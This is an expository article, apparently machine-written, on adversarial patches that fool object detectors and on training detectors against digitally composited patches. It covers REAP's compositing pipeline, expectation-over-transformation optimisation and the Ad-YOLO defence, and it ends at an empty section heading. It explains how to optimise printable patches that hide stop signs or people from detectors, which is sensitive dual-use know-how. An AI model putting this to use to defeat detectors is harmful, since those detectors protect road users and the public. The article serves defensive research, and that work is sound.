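# Adversarial training of object detectors on composited images, and whether it protects against printed patches

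## Detectors, adversarial patches and the idea of training against them

An object detector is a neural network that locates and labels the objects in an image. Cars use detectors to find road signs and pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find people. An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to one region of the image, that an attacker has optimised to make a detector fail. The attacker can print the pattern and stick it on a sign, wear it or lay it on the road, without access to the camera or the computer behind it. One defence is to train the detector on photographs into which a program has pasted such patches, keeping the correct labels, in the hope that the detector will then withstand printed patches too. Most of the evidence for this defence comes from tests in which the patches were also pasted into the images digitally.

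### What a detector outputs

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector YOLO v2 produces this list. It divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a size, a probability that it contains any object (the box confidence, or objectness) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product is below a threshold, 0.1 in the paper's set-up. Non-max suppression then removes boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one. Other detectors, such as Faster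 R-CNN, first propose regions and then label each one, but the final list has the same form.

A detector is harder to attack than a classifier because, to hide a stop sign, a patch has to keep the score of every box that might detect the sign below the threshold, even as the sign moves to other grid cells or changes size. Eykholt and colleagues therefore designed their attack to minimise the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any cell.

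### Scoring a detector

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They measure the fit by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its intersection over union exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. If several boxes fit the same object, only the most confident one counts as correct and the others are false positives (*A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models*, 2021).

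Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes. AP50 is this area at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes and usually also over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so tightly drawn boxes score higher. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) points out that plain accuracy can't be calculated, because an image contains no countable set of "non-objects" to get right.

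Work on patches adds a pair of simpler figures. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real objects that the detector misses or mislabels. The attack success rate (ASR) leaves out the objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patched traffic signs, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{objects detected without the patch and not detected with it}}{\text{objects detected without the patch}}.$$

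An invented example shows how the figures relate. A set of photographs contains ten stop signs and no other class. Without patches, the detector finds eight of them. It also falsely reports a stop sign on a shop awning, with less confidence than any of the eight. Each correct box overlaps its sign by 0.68. With a patch on every sign, the detector misses three of those eight as well as the original two, and it reports one of the remaining five with less confidence than the awning.

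| | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 2/10 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |
| ASR | – | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| AP50 | 80% | 48% |
| mAP | 32% | 19% |

Without the patch, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.8, so AP50 is 0.8. With the patch, precision is 1 for the first four signs but falls to 5/6 at the fifth, because the false detection on the awning now ranks above it. AP50 is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 × 5/6 ≈ 0.48. The boxes pass only four of the ten overlap thresholds (0.50 to 0.65), so mAP is 0.4 times AP50 in both columns.

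FNR and ASR depend on the confidence threshold the tester sets. AP50 does too if the detector discards low-confidence boxes before the precision-recall curve is computed. In Lee and Kolter (2019), *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, unattacked YOLOv3 scores 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. A difference of about 15 points between two studies may therefore come from the threshold alone.

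### What a patch is for, and where it goes

Most patches are meant to hide an object. Eykholt and colleagues printed a stop-sign poster that YOLO v2 failed to recognise in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With printed stickers on a real sign, the figures were 85% and 63.5%. Other attacks change the object's class. Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter attack produced stop signs that a detector still boxes but labels as something else. Patches can also create false detections. For *APRICOT*, a collection of photographs of printed patches, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) optimised patterns that make detectors report a person, a suitcase or a clock where there is only a piece of card. As an example of the danger, they describe a self-driving car that mistakes a patch on the road for another car and swerves to avoid it.

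The metric has to match the attack's aim. Hingun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the sign is either hidden or mislabelled. A patch that makes the detector report an object that isn't there lowers precision but doesn't change the false negative rate (FNR) or the attack success rate (ASR), so a defence can score perfectly on both rates without protecting against false detections.

A patch can sit on the object or beside it. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced adversarial patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using classifiers. Their printed sticker, placed on a table next to a banana, changed the label of the whole photograph to "toaster". Lee and Kolter found that a patch can also suppress a detector's output elsewhere in the image, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to report a toaster at the sticker and leave the rest of the image alone. In Lee and Kolter's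 digital test, a patch pasted at random positions away from any particular object cut YOLOv3's AP50 from 55.4% to 13.8% across the 80 classes of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. In a webcam demonstration, the printed patch also suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, though it had less effect on distant objects and failed against the most confident detections.

The most effective placement for a patch may differ between digital tests and printed ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. The strips worked better digitally, cutting the detector's objectness by 85.51% on average. When both were printed and filmed from above, the roof patch worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

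### Why a print must survive changes of view

An attacker with access to the image file knows every pixel that the detector will receive. An attacker with a printer does not. The printer shifts colours, the sun adds glare, and the camera may stand near or far, straight ahead or off to one side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that ordinary adversarial images often stop working after small changes of this kind. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, is to put the changes into the optimisation. For a detector, Lee and Kolter write it as

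$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J(h_\theta(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y)\,\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is a photograph with correct boxes and labels $y$, and $t$ is a random transformation. $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph, $h_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, and $J$ is the loss, which grows as the detector's output departs from $y$. The attacker draws a photograph and a transformation, pastes the patch in, and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of the patch to raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, clips the colours to valid pixel values, and draws again. After thousands of rounds, the patch works reasonably well on average across the range of photographs and transformations. It is also a universal patch, since the same $\delta$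 must work on all the photographs.

The attacker chooses the range of transformations. Lee and Kolter rotated the patch by up to 10 degrees in the image plane and 5 degrees out of it, varied its side from 80 to 120 pixels, and scaled its brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6. Attackers often also penalise colours that printers cannot reproduce (the non-printability score) and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels (total variation). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains that a camera is unlikely to capture such jumps. By optimising over a range of transformations, Athalye and colleagues produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints.

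Printed patches can also fail completely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues used Lee and Kolter's method to optimise patches over random rotation, scale, position and brightness. They printed the patches and filmed them from a drone around a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet. The prints had no effect. They caution that they did not explore the settings systematically and judged some results by eye. Because the detectors had no defence, a test with those prints would have made any defence look perfect.

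### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss small on a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training puts an opponent into the loop. For each example the opponent first looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most; the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example, with its correct label kept. The trainer repeats both steps throughout the run, because a change that defeated the old weights may do nothing to the new ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as

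$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. If the loss is small for everything in $S$, no attack in $S$ succeeds. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside $S$, and in practice training only estimates the inner maximum, using a limited number of gradient steps.

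Mądry and colleagues worked with classifiers and with faint perturbations: every pixel may change, but only by a tiny amount. For detectors a common limit is 4/255, about 1.6% of the brightness range. Such a change is invisible to people and practically impossible to produce with a printer, since it would have to cover the whole scene, sky included. A patch reverses the terms. It leaves most of the image alone and may change the pixels inside its own region as much as it likes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, express this with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

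$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),\, y\big)\Big].$$

$L_d$ is the detector's loss, $f_\theta$ is the detector, and $\beta$ is a large bound, such as 1, which allows the full brightness range. One photograph can hold many objects, so $M$ can include a region on each of them. A detector hardened against faint noise has trained on a different $S$, so its resistance to patches has to be tested. Resistance to one patch attack also has to be tested against others. *LipSSD* (2026) describes adversarial training as the most common defence without formal guarantees, and warns that its dependence on a particular attack objective, size limit and loss may prevent it from generalising to unseen attacks.

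The maximum in this formula is inside the average, whereas in expectation over transformation it is outside. Each training photograph can therefore receive its own worst patch, while a printed patch has to be the same in every photograph. The average of the separate worst cases is never lower than the worst case for one shared patch, so in theory the defender trains against an attack at least as strong as any printed patch. But this holds only if the printed patch, as the camera records it, lies within the set of changes that the training covered. Glare, creases or an odd angle that the pasted patches never showed can put it outside that set.

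### Why defenders paste instead of print

Training on photographs of real prints would cover those effects, but collecting enough photographs would take too much work. Braunegg and colleagues needed 20 volunteer photographers and a summer to collect 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They released the photographs for developing and testing defences, without a training set. A single training pass over the 20,000 street scenes in Mapillary Vistas, the dataset behind REAP, with a new patch in each scene, would need about twenty times as many photographs, and training takes many passes.

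More money would not remove the other obstacle, which is that nobody can compute a gradient through a printer, a sheet of card and a camera. The patches have to change as the detector changes, and to improve a patch the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. A program that pastes the patch into the photograph can be built entirely from differentiable operations, which let the gradient through. Hingun and colleagues built theirs that way so that it could be used for both attacks and adversarial training. The photograph also keeps the boxes and labels that people have already made for it.

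It is hard to judge from attack results alone how closely a pasted patch matches a printed one. In APRICOT, patches made for Faster R-CNN caused a false detection in that detector 89% of the time when pasted into photographs and 43% of the time when printed. Some of that drop may come from size, since the printed patches generally filled only about 2% of the picture and larger patches fool detectors more often. A detector that withstands pasted patches should also withstand printed ones if printing only weakens the patch, but it may not if printing turns the patch into a pattern that the training never covered.

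## How a patch is composited into a photograph

How closely a pasted patch resembles a printed one depends on the program that pastes it. A simple program places a flat square on the photograph, while a more sophisticated one estimates the object's angle and lighting, then tilts and shades the patch to match.

### Kinds of composite

The most direct method pastes the patch onto an object in a real photograph. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used it to hide people from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs from INRIA, a collection of pedestrian pictures, and placed the patch at a fixed position relative to each box the detector drew. Before pasting the patch, they rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, scaled it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast, all at random. Because the detector supplies the boxes, the photographs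 need no manual annotation, and an attacker could optimise a patch on footage from the target camera. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still uses much the same method on the same photographs.

These composites are simplified. The patch's angle and brightness are random, so it may look bright on a person standing in deep shade, or face the camera squarely when the person does not. Its position is also only roughly right. Thys and colleagues noticed that when their patch failed to hide someone, it was usually away from the middle of the body.

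Pasting a synthetic object onto a real background is simpler still. Hingun and colleagues built a benchmark that does this to compare with REAP. The program puts the patch on a drawing of a sign, using one drawing for each type, then rotates the drawing by up to 15 degrees and places it at random in a street photograph. They optimised the patches on 50 backgrounds and tested them on 2,000 for each type of sign. The drawings have no dirt or shadow, and patches succeed far more often on them than on REAP's realistic composites.

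Because people's bodies bend and turn, some researchers render a 3D figure wearing the pattern, rather than drawing the pattern flat, and place the rendering on a real background. Thys and colleagues had already suggested applying the patch as a texture on a 3D model of a person. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors that uses printed garments, places eight rendered samples on each background image, which gives 3,696 test images for each method it compares. A rendered pattern can follow the shape of the body, but its lighting may not match the photograph's.

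Fully simulated scenes use no photograph. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses a game engine to render 12,562 aerial views of a city, so the camera's height and angle are known exactly for each one. But somebody has to model everything in the scene. Shrestha and colleagues had ten target vehicles, kept three of them for testing, and warn that so few leave wide uncertainty in every result. Hingun and colleagues also object that simulators lose a good deal of realism. Their own method keeps the photograph of a real street and simulates only the patch.

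### From a sign's outline to a perspective warp

REAP contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, and stores separate geometric and lighting settings for each sign. Vistas supplies segmentation masks that show which pixels belong to each sign. It does not label the signs by type, so Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on a second sign dataset to sort them. The main version of the benchmark has 100 common types of sign, and a simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 groups based on shape and size.

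The sorting determines the patch's scale, because Hingun and colleagues specify patches in inches and look up a standard American sign size for each group in REAP-S. A stop sign counts as 36 inches wide, so a 10-inch patch covers a little over a quarter of its width. The sign in the photograph may be a different size, since stop signs also come in 24 and 48 inches and the photographs come from all over the world. On a 24-inch sign, a real 10-inch patch would cover one and a half times as much of the width as the composite shows.

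To place the patch, the program needs four keypoints on the sign. It finds them from the mask:

1. It traces the contour of the mask.
2. It takes the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the contour. This fills in notches left by annotation errors or by objects in front of the sign.
3. It fits an ellipse to the hull. If the fit is poor, the sign isn't round, and the program fits a polygon instead.
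4. It compares the shape with the classifier's prediction and flags any mismatch for a person to inspect.

On a polygonal sign the keypoints are four chosen corners, and on a round sign they are the ends of the long and short axes of the ellipse it forms in the photograph. Hingun and colleagues then checked all the annotations by eye and corrected any errors.

The keypoints fix a perspective transform, which sends a point $(u,v)$ on the flat, front-facing sign to a point $(x,y)$ in the photograph:

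$$x=\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\qquad y=\frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}.$$

Each keypoint gives two equations, so four keypoints determine the eight unknowns. The denominator makes the far edge of a tilted sign shorter than the near edge. A triangular sign has only three corners, which give six equations, so REAP sets $h_7$ and $h_8$ to zero, leaving an affine transform. An affine transform can stretch and skew the patch but keeps parallel edges parallel, so it can't reproduce the narrowing with distance.

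### Relighting the patch

A patch designed on a screen can run from pure black (0) to pure white (1). A sign in a photograph rarely spans that range, since shade darkens its whites and haze lifts its blacks. Hingun and colleagues adjust every pixel value $P$ of the patch with a linear rule,

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta,$$

in which $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. They estimate both numbers from the sign already in the picture. They pool the red, green and blue values of all its pixels, take the 20th percentile as $\beta$, and take the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles as $\alpha$. Black on the screen then becomes the sign's 20th-percentile value, and white becomes its 80th. They prefer percentiles to the darkest and brightest pixels because a few stray pixels could distort those.

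If the 20th percentile of pixel values on a shaded sign is 0.1 and the 80th is 0.6, then $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. A light patch pixel of 0.9 becomes $0.5\times0.9+0.1=0.55$, and a dark one of 0.1 becomes $0.5\times0.1+0.1=0.15$. The difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, so the patch keeps its pattern at half the contrast.

All three colour channels share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Hingun and colleagues explain that separate values for each channel would change the patch's hue completely, because the sign's own paint would tint it. With shared values, however, the rule can't reproduce coloured light, such as the orange light of a low sun.

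The rule can also give a wrong estimate of the lighting, because it uses the sign's pixels, which depend on the sign's design as well. If black lettering covers less than a fifth of a white sign, both percentiles may fall on white paint. The estimated contrast would then be close to zero, and the patch would look pale and flat even in good light.

### Blending, and why the steps must be differentiable

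REAP relights the patch first, then warps it, and finally blends it into the photograph:

$$X'=t_g(M)\odot t_g(t_l(P))+\big(1-t_g(M)\big)\odot X.$$

$X$ is the original photograph and $X'$ is the composite. The patch mask $M$ is 1 where the patch lies on the flat sign and 0 elsewhere. $t_l$ is the relighting, $t_g$ is the perspective warp, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The composite shows the patch where the warped mask is 1 and the original photograph where it is 0.

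A pixel of the photograph seldom lines up with a single pixel of the patch, so the warp uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest patch pixels. It interpolates the mask the same way, which gives the mask values between 0 and 1 at the patch's border. For example, if an edge pixel has a mask value of 0.6, and the relit patch is 0.55 there and the sign underneath is 0.20, the composite value is $0.6\times0.55+0.4\times0.20=0.41$. This blending softens the edge, which would look jagged if the patch were simply cut out and pasted on.

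To reach the patch's pixels, the gradient of the detector's loss $J$ has to travel back through the blend, the warp and the relighting. With the interpolation weights written as a matrix $W$, the whole path is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\alpha\,W^{\top}\!\left(t_g(M)\odot\frac{\partial J}{\partial X'}\right).$$

In the example, if a single patch pixel supplies the whole patch value at that edge, raising it by 0.1 raises the composite by $0.6\times0.5\times0.1=0.03$. In the middle of the patch, where the mask is 1, the same change would raise the composite by 0.05. A step with hard jumps, such as rounding each colour to the nearest of a few inks, would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would give the optimiser no information about how to change the patch.

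Only the steps that the patch's pixels pass through have to be differentiable. The contour tracing, the ellipse fit and the percentiles depend only on the original photograph, so REAP computes them once and stores the results, which also let people correct them by hand. With these results stored, one graphics processor can process one or two large images a second, including running the detector, and evaluating the whole benchmark takes about five hours.

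### The realism test

Hingun and colleagues tested how closely the composites match real prints by taking 44 pairs of photographs, covering 11 signs in four places with different light. One photograph in each pair shows the bare sign, and the other shows the same sign with a printed patch. They rendered the patch digitally onto the first photograph and compared the result with the second.

The geometric error was the root mean square distance, in image coordinates, between the corners of the rendered patch and those of the printed one. The lighting error was measured by comparing their pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

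| Method | Mean error (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| **Corner position** | |
| Move and scale only | 1.72 ± 1.19 |
| Affine transform | 1.35 ± 0.49 |
| Perspective transform | 1.13 ± 0.41 |
| **Pixel values** | |
| Percentile rule, pooled red, green and blue | 0.110 ± 0.034 |
| Fitted polynomial, same colour channels | 0.113 ± 0.037 |

The perspective transform cuts the corner error by about a third compared with moving and scaling, and its results vary much less from picture to picture. For lighting, a polynomial fit did practically as well as the percentile rule. The 20th percentile was chosen by trying several values on these same 44 pairs, so its error might be slightly larger on new photographs.

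An error of 0.110 is about seven times the 4/255 limit that researchers often set for faint adversarial noise. A patch relies on much stronger contrasts than such noise does, so it may well survive an error of this size. The test can't show whether it does, because it compares corners and pixels rather than detector outputs. It also used the true patch corners, marked by hand, when checking the lighting, so it never measured errors in corner position and lighting together.

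Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared a model's responses to printed patches and to digital composites, though the model was an image classifier rather than an object detector. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each object about 300 times. They then predicted the results digitally, both with a flat overlay warped to suit each view and by embedding the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene made from photographs. Across all views, the printed patches succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with predictions of 51.7% from the overlay and 46.0% from the reconstruction.

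The overlay's average looks accurate because its errors partly cancel. Within one metre and at more than 45 degrees from the front, the print succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but the overlay predicted 59.9%. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can keep a front-facing look that a real patch loses at a slant. Slant can't explain all the errors, since between one and three metres at the same angles the print succeeded 66.9% of the time and the overlay predicted too little. The reconstruction was also inaccurate beyond three metres, where it predicted 42.2% for frontal views against 24.7% for the print. REAP takes its warp from the sign's corners and may do better than this overlay, but corner errors alone aren't enough to establish that.

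### What the linear model leaves out

REAP applies one contrast and one brightness to each sign, which assumes that the printer reproduced the patch's colours perfectly and that a single even light fell on it. The first assumption fails because printers distort colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the results. The median colour was off by 14.4 on a standard scale of colour difference where about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. A linear rule with the same values for all channels can only dull every colour by the same factor, so it can't dull a bright green more than a brown.

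It is less clear how much this affects a detector. Shrestha and colleagues optimised one aerial patch with an idealised set of colours and another with the colours their printer could produce. In composites, the printable patch was weaker against all four detectors they tried, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points in a single run. But neither patch did much more than an ordinary, non-adversarial decal of the same size, beating it by at most 2.6 points on any detector.

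Light on a real surface is rarely even. If a shadow edge crosses the sign, the percentile rule pools the bright and dark halves and applies one compromise adjustment to the whole patch. A glossy print may also show a highlight that moves as the camera moves. Shrestha and colleagues handle such effects by drawing new random values for the material's reflectance, the gloss and the light at every optimisation step. This prepares a patch for a range of conditions but does not match it to any particular photograph. REAP's blending equation also has no term for objects in front of the sign, so a branch hanging across the patch area would disappear behind the patch.

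Distance brings haze and blur. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, photographed printed images from near and far and found that simply shrinking a digital patch matches the real print less and less as distance grows. They model haze as

$$I_d=I\,e^{-kd}+S\,(1-e^{-kd}),$$

where $I$ is the colour seen close up, $S$ the colour of the sky behind, $d$ the distance and $k$ the thickness of the haze. This is again a contrast factor plus an offset, so REAP's rule can capture the fading, though not the bluish tint.

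A pixel-by-pixel rule cannot reproduce blur, because blur mixes neighbouring pixels. Each sensor element in a camera averages all the light that falls on it, and a filter in front of the sensor spreads the light further. Bilinear interpolation uses only four patch pixels for each pixel of the photograph. If a patch shrinks to a quarter of its width, 16 of its pixels fall within each photograph pixel and the warp leaves out most of them, so the composite can keep fine contrasts that a camera would have smoothed away. Cheng and colleagues add the blur, along with the sharpening and contrast filters that cameras apply by default. Their converter has only 15 adjustable values, which they fit to the photographs of real prints. It is differentiable, so they could use it while optimising patches.

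Those default filters belong to the camera's image signal processing, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture through steps such as removing noise and balancing colours. The street photograph has been through this processing, but the pasted patch has not. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that earlier attacks of this kind all assumed that the optics, sensor and processing would leave the pattern intact. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption with printed patches, photographing the same scenes with two cameras and four phones. The detector's confidence stayed fairly stable across devices for people without a patch but varied considerably for people with one. The patch by Thys and colleagues hid people in 0% to 35% of the pictures, depending on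 the device.

This processing is difficult to include in a composite because the hardware modules are proprietary and not differentiable, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains. Wei and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a simulated camera and passed the patch through it before pasting. During the optimisation, they changed the settings to make the patch as weak as possible. Patches made this way succeeded in 90% to 100% of the photographs on every device, compared with 55% to 85% without the simulated camera. Each figure comes from only 20 photographs per device, but the gain appears on all six devices and suggests that a more complete composite can produce a patch that works better in print. Training only on simpler composites would not expose a detector to such patches.

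Unlike traffic signs, clothing folds and stretches, and *UV-Attack* (2025) argues that neither basic image transformations nor rigid 3D models can simulate this well. Several attacks on person detectors bend the patch with a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp set by control points. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) adds a transformation that imitates creases, and reports success rates of up to 82% in digital tests and 65% with printed patches. These figures come from two different detectors, so the gap between them does not measure how much printing lowers the success rate.

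### Printability and smoothness penalties

Attackers can also narrow the gap from the other side, by adding the non-printability score and the total variation to what the optimiser minimises. Thys and colleagues minimise

$$L=L_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{nps}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{tv}},$$

where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the penalties count. The non-printability score compares each patch pixel $p$ with a list $C$ of printable colours and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

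$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|.$$

The total variation adds up the differences between each pixel $p$ and its neighbours below and to the right:

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{p}\sqrt{(p-p_{\text{below}})^2+(p-p_{\text{right}})^2}.$$

A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has seven jumps of 0.8, so it adds 5.6 to the penalty. If the four dark pixels are grouped at one end and the four light ones at the other, the row has one jump and adds only 0.8. The penalty therefore steers the optimiser away from fine speckle and towards larger areas of colour.

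Published weights are not directly comparable. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides both penalties by the number of pixels, whereas the sums above grow with the patch's resolution. Woo and Lee set the weights to 0.01 for printability and 2.5 for smoothness, and regard printability as a constraint on the colours, not a way to strengthen the attack.

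Yuan and Zhang varied both penalty weights, including values of zero, and found little change in the distances and angles at which a patch fooled a classifier. They ran this comparison in their reconstructed scenes, which don't model printing faults, so unprintable colours didn't put a patch at a disadvantage. The penalties therefore did little to weaken the attack in these scenes, but printed tests are needed to show whether they help once the patch is on paper.

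The printability score is also limited because it only discourages unprintable colours, and attackers usually compute it against a generic list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead restricted the patch to colours measured from their own printer's chart, which rules out unprintable ones. With the idealised colours, the median patch colour was 8.0 away from the nearest colour the printer could produce, on the same scale of colour difference, and with the measured colours the distance fell to zero.

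A defender has less need for either device. Training without them exposes the detector to patches that no printer could reproduce, but the training attack can still produce printable ones. However, it may use its limited number of steps on fine texture that a camera would never record.

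## Training on a stored or slowly updated set of patches

The cheapest way to use composites in training is to make the patches once. The defender optimises a set of patches against an ordinary detector, pastes them into the training photographs and trains the detector again. Pasting a patch costs almost nothing, whereas optimising one takes thousands of gradient steps, so most of the extra work is over before the final training begins. In the notation used earlier for printed patches, the training solves

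$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; t\sim\mathcal{T},\; \delta\in\Phi}\big[\,J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\,\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the stored set of patches.

This formula replaces the inner maximum of full adversarial training with an average over a fixed list of patches that were the worst for some earlier weights. The detector can therefore reach a low loss by learning the patches on the list. If it learns that a certain swirl of colours on a torso indicates a person, the stored patches stop working, but an attacker can optimise a different swirl against the new weights. Li and colleagues also warn that if the patch is always pasted at the same place in the bounding box, the detector may infer the box's position from the patch.

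### Ad-YOLO and its 200 patches

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, applied the recipe to people and the detector YOLOv2. They trained the detector on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs covering 20 object classes. Then they used the method of Thys and colleagues to make patches against it on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, pasted the patches into those photographs and retrained the detector. After three cycles of attack and retraining, they had four successive models. Each cycle added variety to the set of patches, because patches made against different models varied greatly, unlike those made against the same model.

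Ji and colleagues ran five attacks on each of four models, each from a different starting pattern. They saved ten patches at equal intervals from every run and used 160 of the resulting 200 for training. Making this set took about 84 GPU-days, because each model took four days on four GPUs and each of the 20 attack runs took a day on one. The final training then took no more computation than ordinary training.

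The final detector, Ad-YOLO, also has an extra class called "patch". Each composite has labels for both the patch and the person wearing it, and the detector learns to detect both. Ji and colleagues chose this design because YOLOv2 is good at detecting objects that overlap.

In digital tests, Ad-YOLO reached a person AP of 79.70% on the people and patches it had trained on and 77.82% when both were new. On clean pictures, its person AP was 86.91%, slightly below YOLOv2's 88.13%. The new patches may have closely resembled the training patches, however, because ten patches from one run are stages of the same optimisation, so a test patch could be a slightly earlier or later version of a training patch. All 200 patches also came from a single attack method.

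In a harder test, Ji and colleagues optimised a fresh patch against each detector, including Ad-YOLO, with full access to its weights. Under these digital attacks, person AP was 33.93% for YOLOv2 and 80.31% for Ad-YOLO. The three retrained models from the cycles, which have no patch class, scored between 56.38% and 61.65%. Compared with YOLOv2, plain retraining on stored patches raised AP by 22 to 28 points, and Ad-YOLO raised it by 46. The patch class was not the only difference, since Ad-YOLO also trained on a larger and more varied set.

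There is reason to doubt the 80.31%, because it is higher than the 77.82% that Ad-YOLO scored against stored patches made for other models. An attacker who knew Ad-YOLO's weights could have done more damage by reusing one of those old patches, so the new attack can't have found the strongest patch available. This may be because the attack minimised the objectness score. A box around the patch should also have high objectness in Ad-YOLO, which detects patches as well as people, so much of the optimisation may have gone into hiding the patch instead of the person. Attacking the person score alone would test this explanation.

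Ji and colleagues also photographed people wearing printed patches, but they show only example pictures and give no detection rates.

### The adaptive retest

Four years later, Li and colleagues included Ad-YOLO among the defences they compared with PBCAT, their own training method. They attacked each defence digitally with full knowledge of it. Both studies used the attack of Thys and colleagues on INRIA photographs, yet the results are very different:

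| Person AP on INRIA, digital tests | Ji and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
| Undefended, no patch | 88.13% | 96.2% |
| Undefended, attacked | 33.93% | 37.3% |
| Ad-YOLO, no patch | 86.91% | 90.0% |
| Ad-YOLO, attacked | 80.31% | 39.0% |

The gain shrinks from 46 points to less than two. The rebuilt Ad-YOLO scored 0.5% and 0.2% against adversarial textures covering a rendered person's clothes, about the same as a detector with no defence.

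Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They had no source code for Ad-YOLO, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description, and they replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN so that all the defences used the same detector. Their version may simply be worse than the original, since it lost 6.2 points on clean pictures and the original lost 1.2.

The change of detector may also have made the attack stronger. Faster R-CNN's final boxes have class scores but no separate objectness score, so an attack has to target something else, such as the person score. If the 2021 attack was weak because some of its optimization was wasted on hiding the patch, the change could have fixed that. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to run a stronger attack on the original YOLOv2 version. Without that test, the retest does not prove that the original Ad-YOLO failed, but the 80.31% is poor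 evidence that it withstands an informed attacker.

### Retraining on a larger stored set

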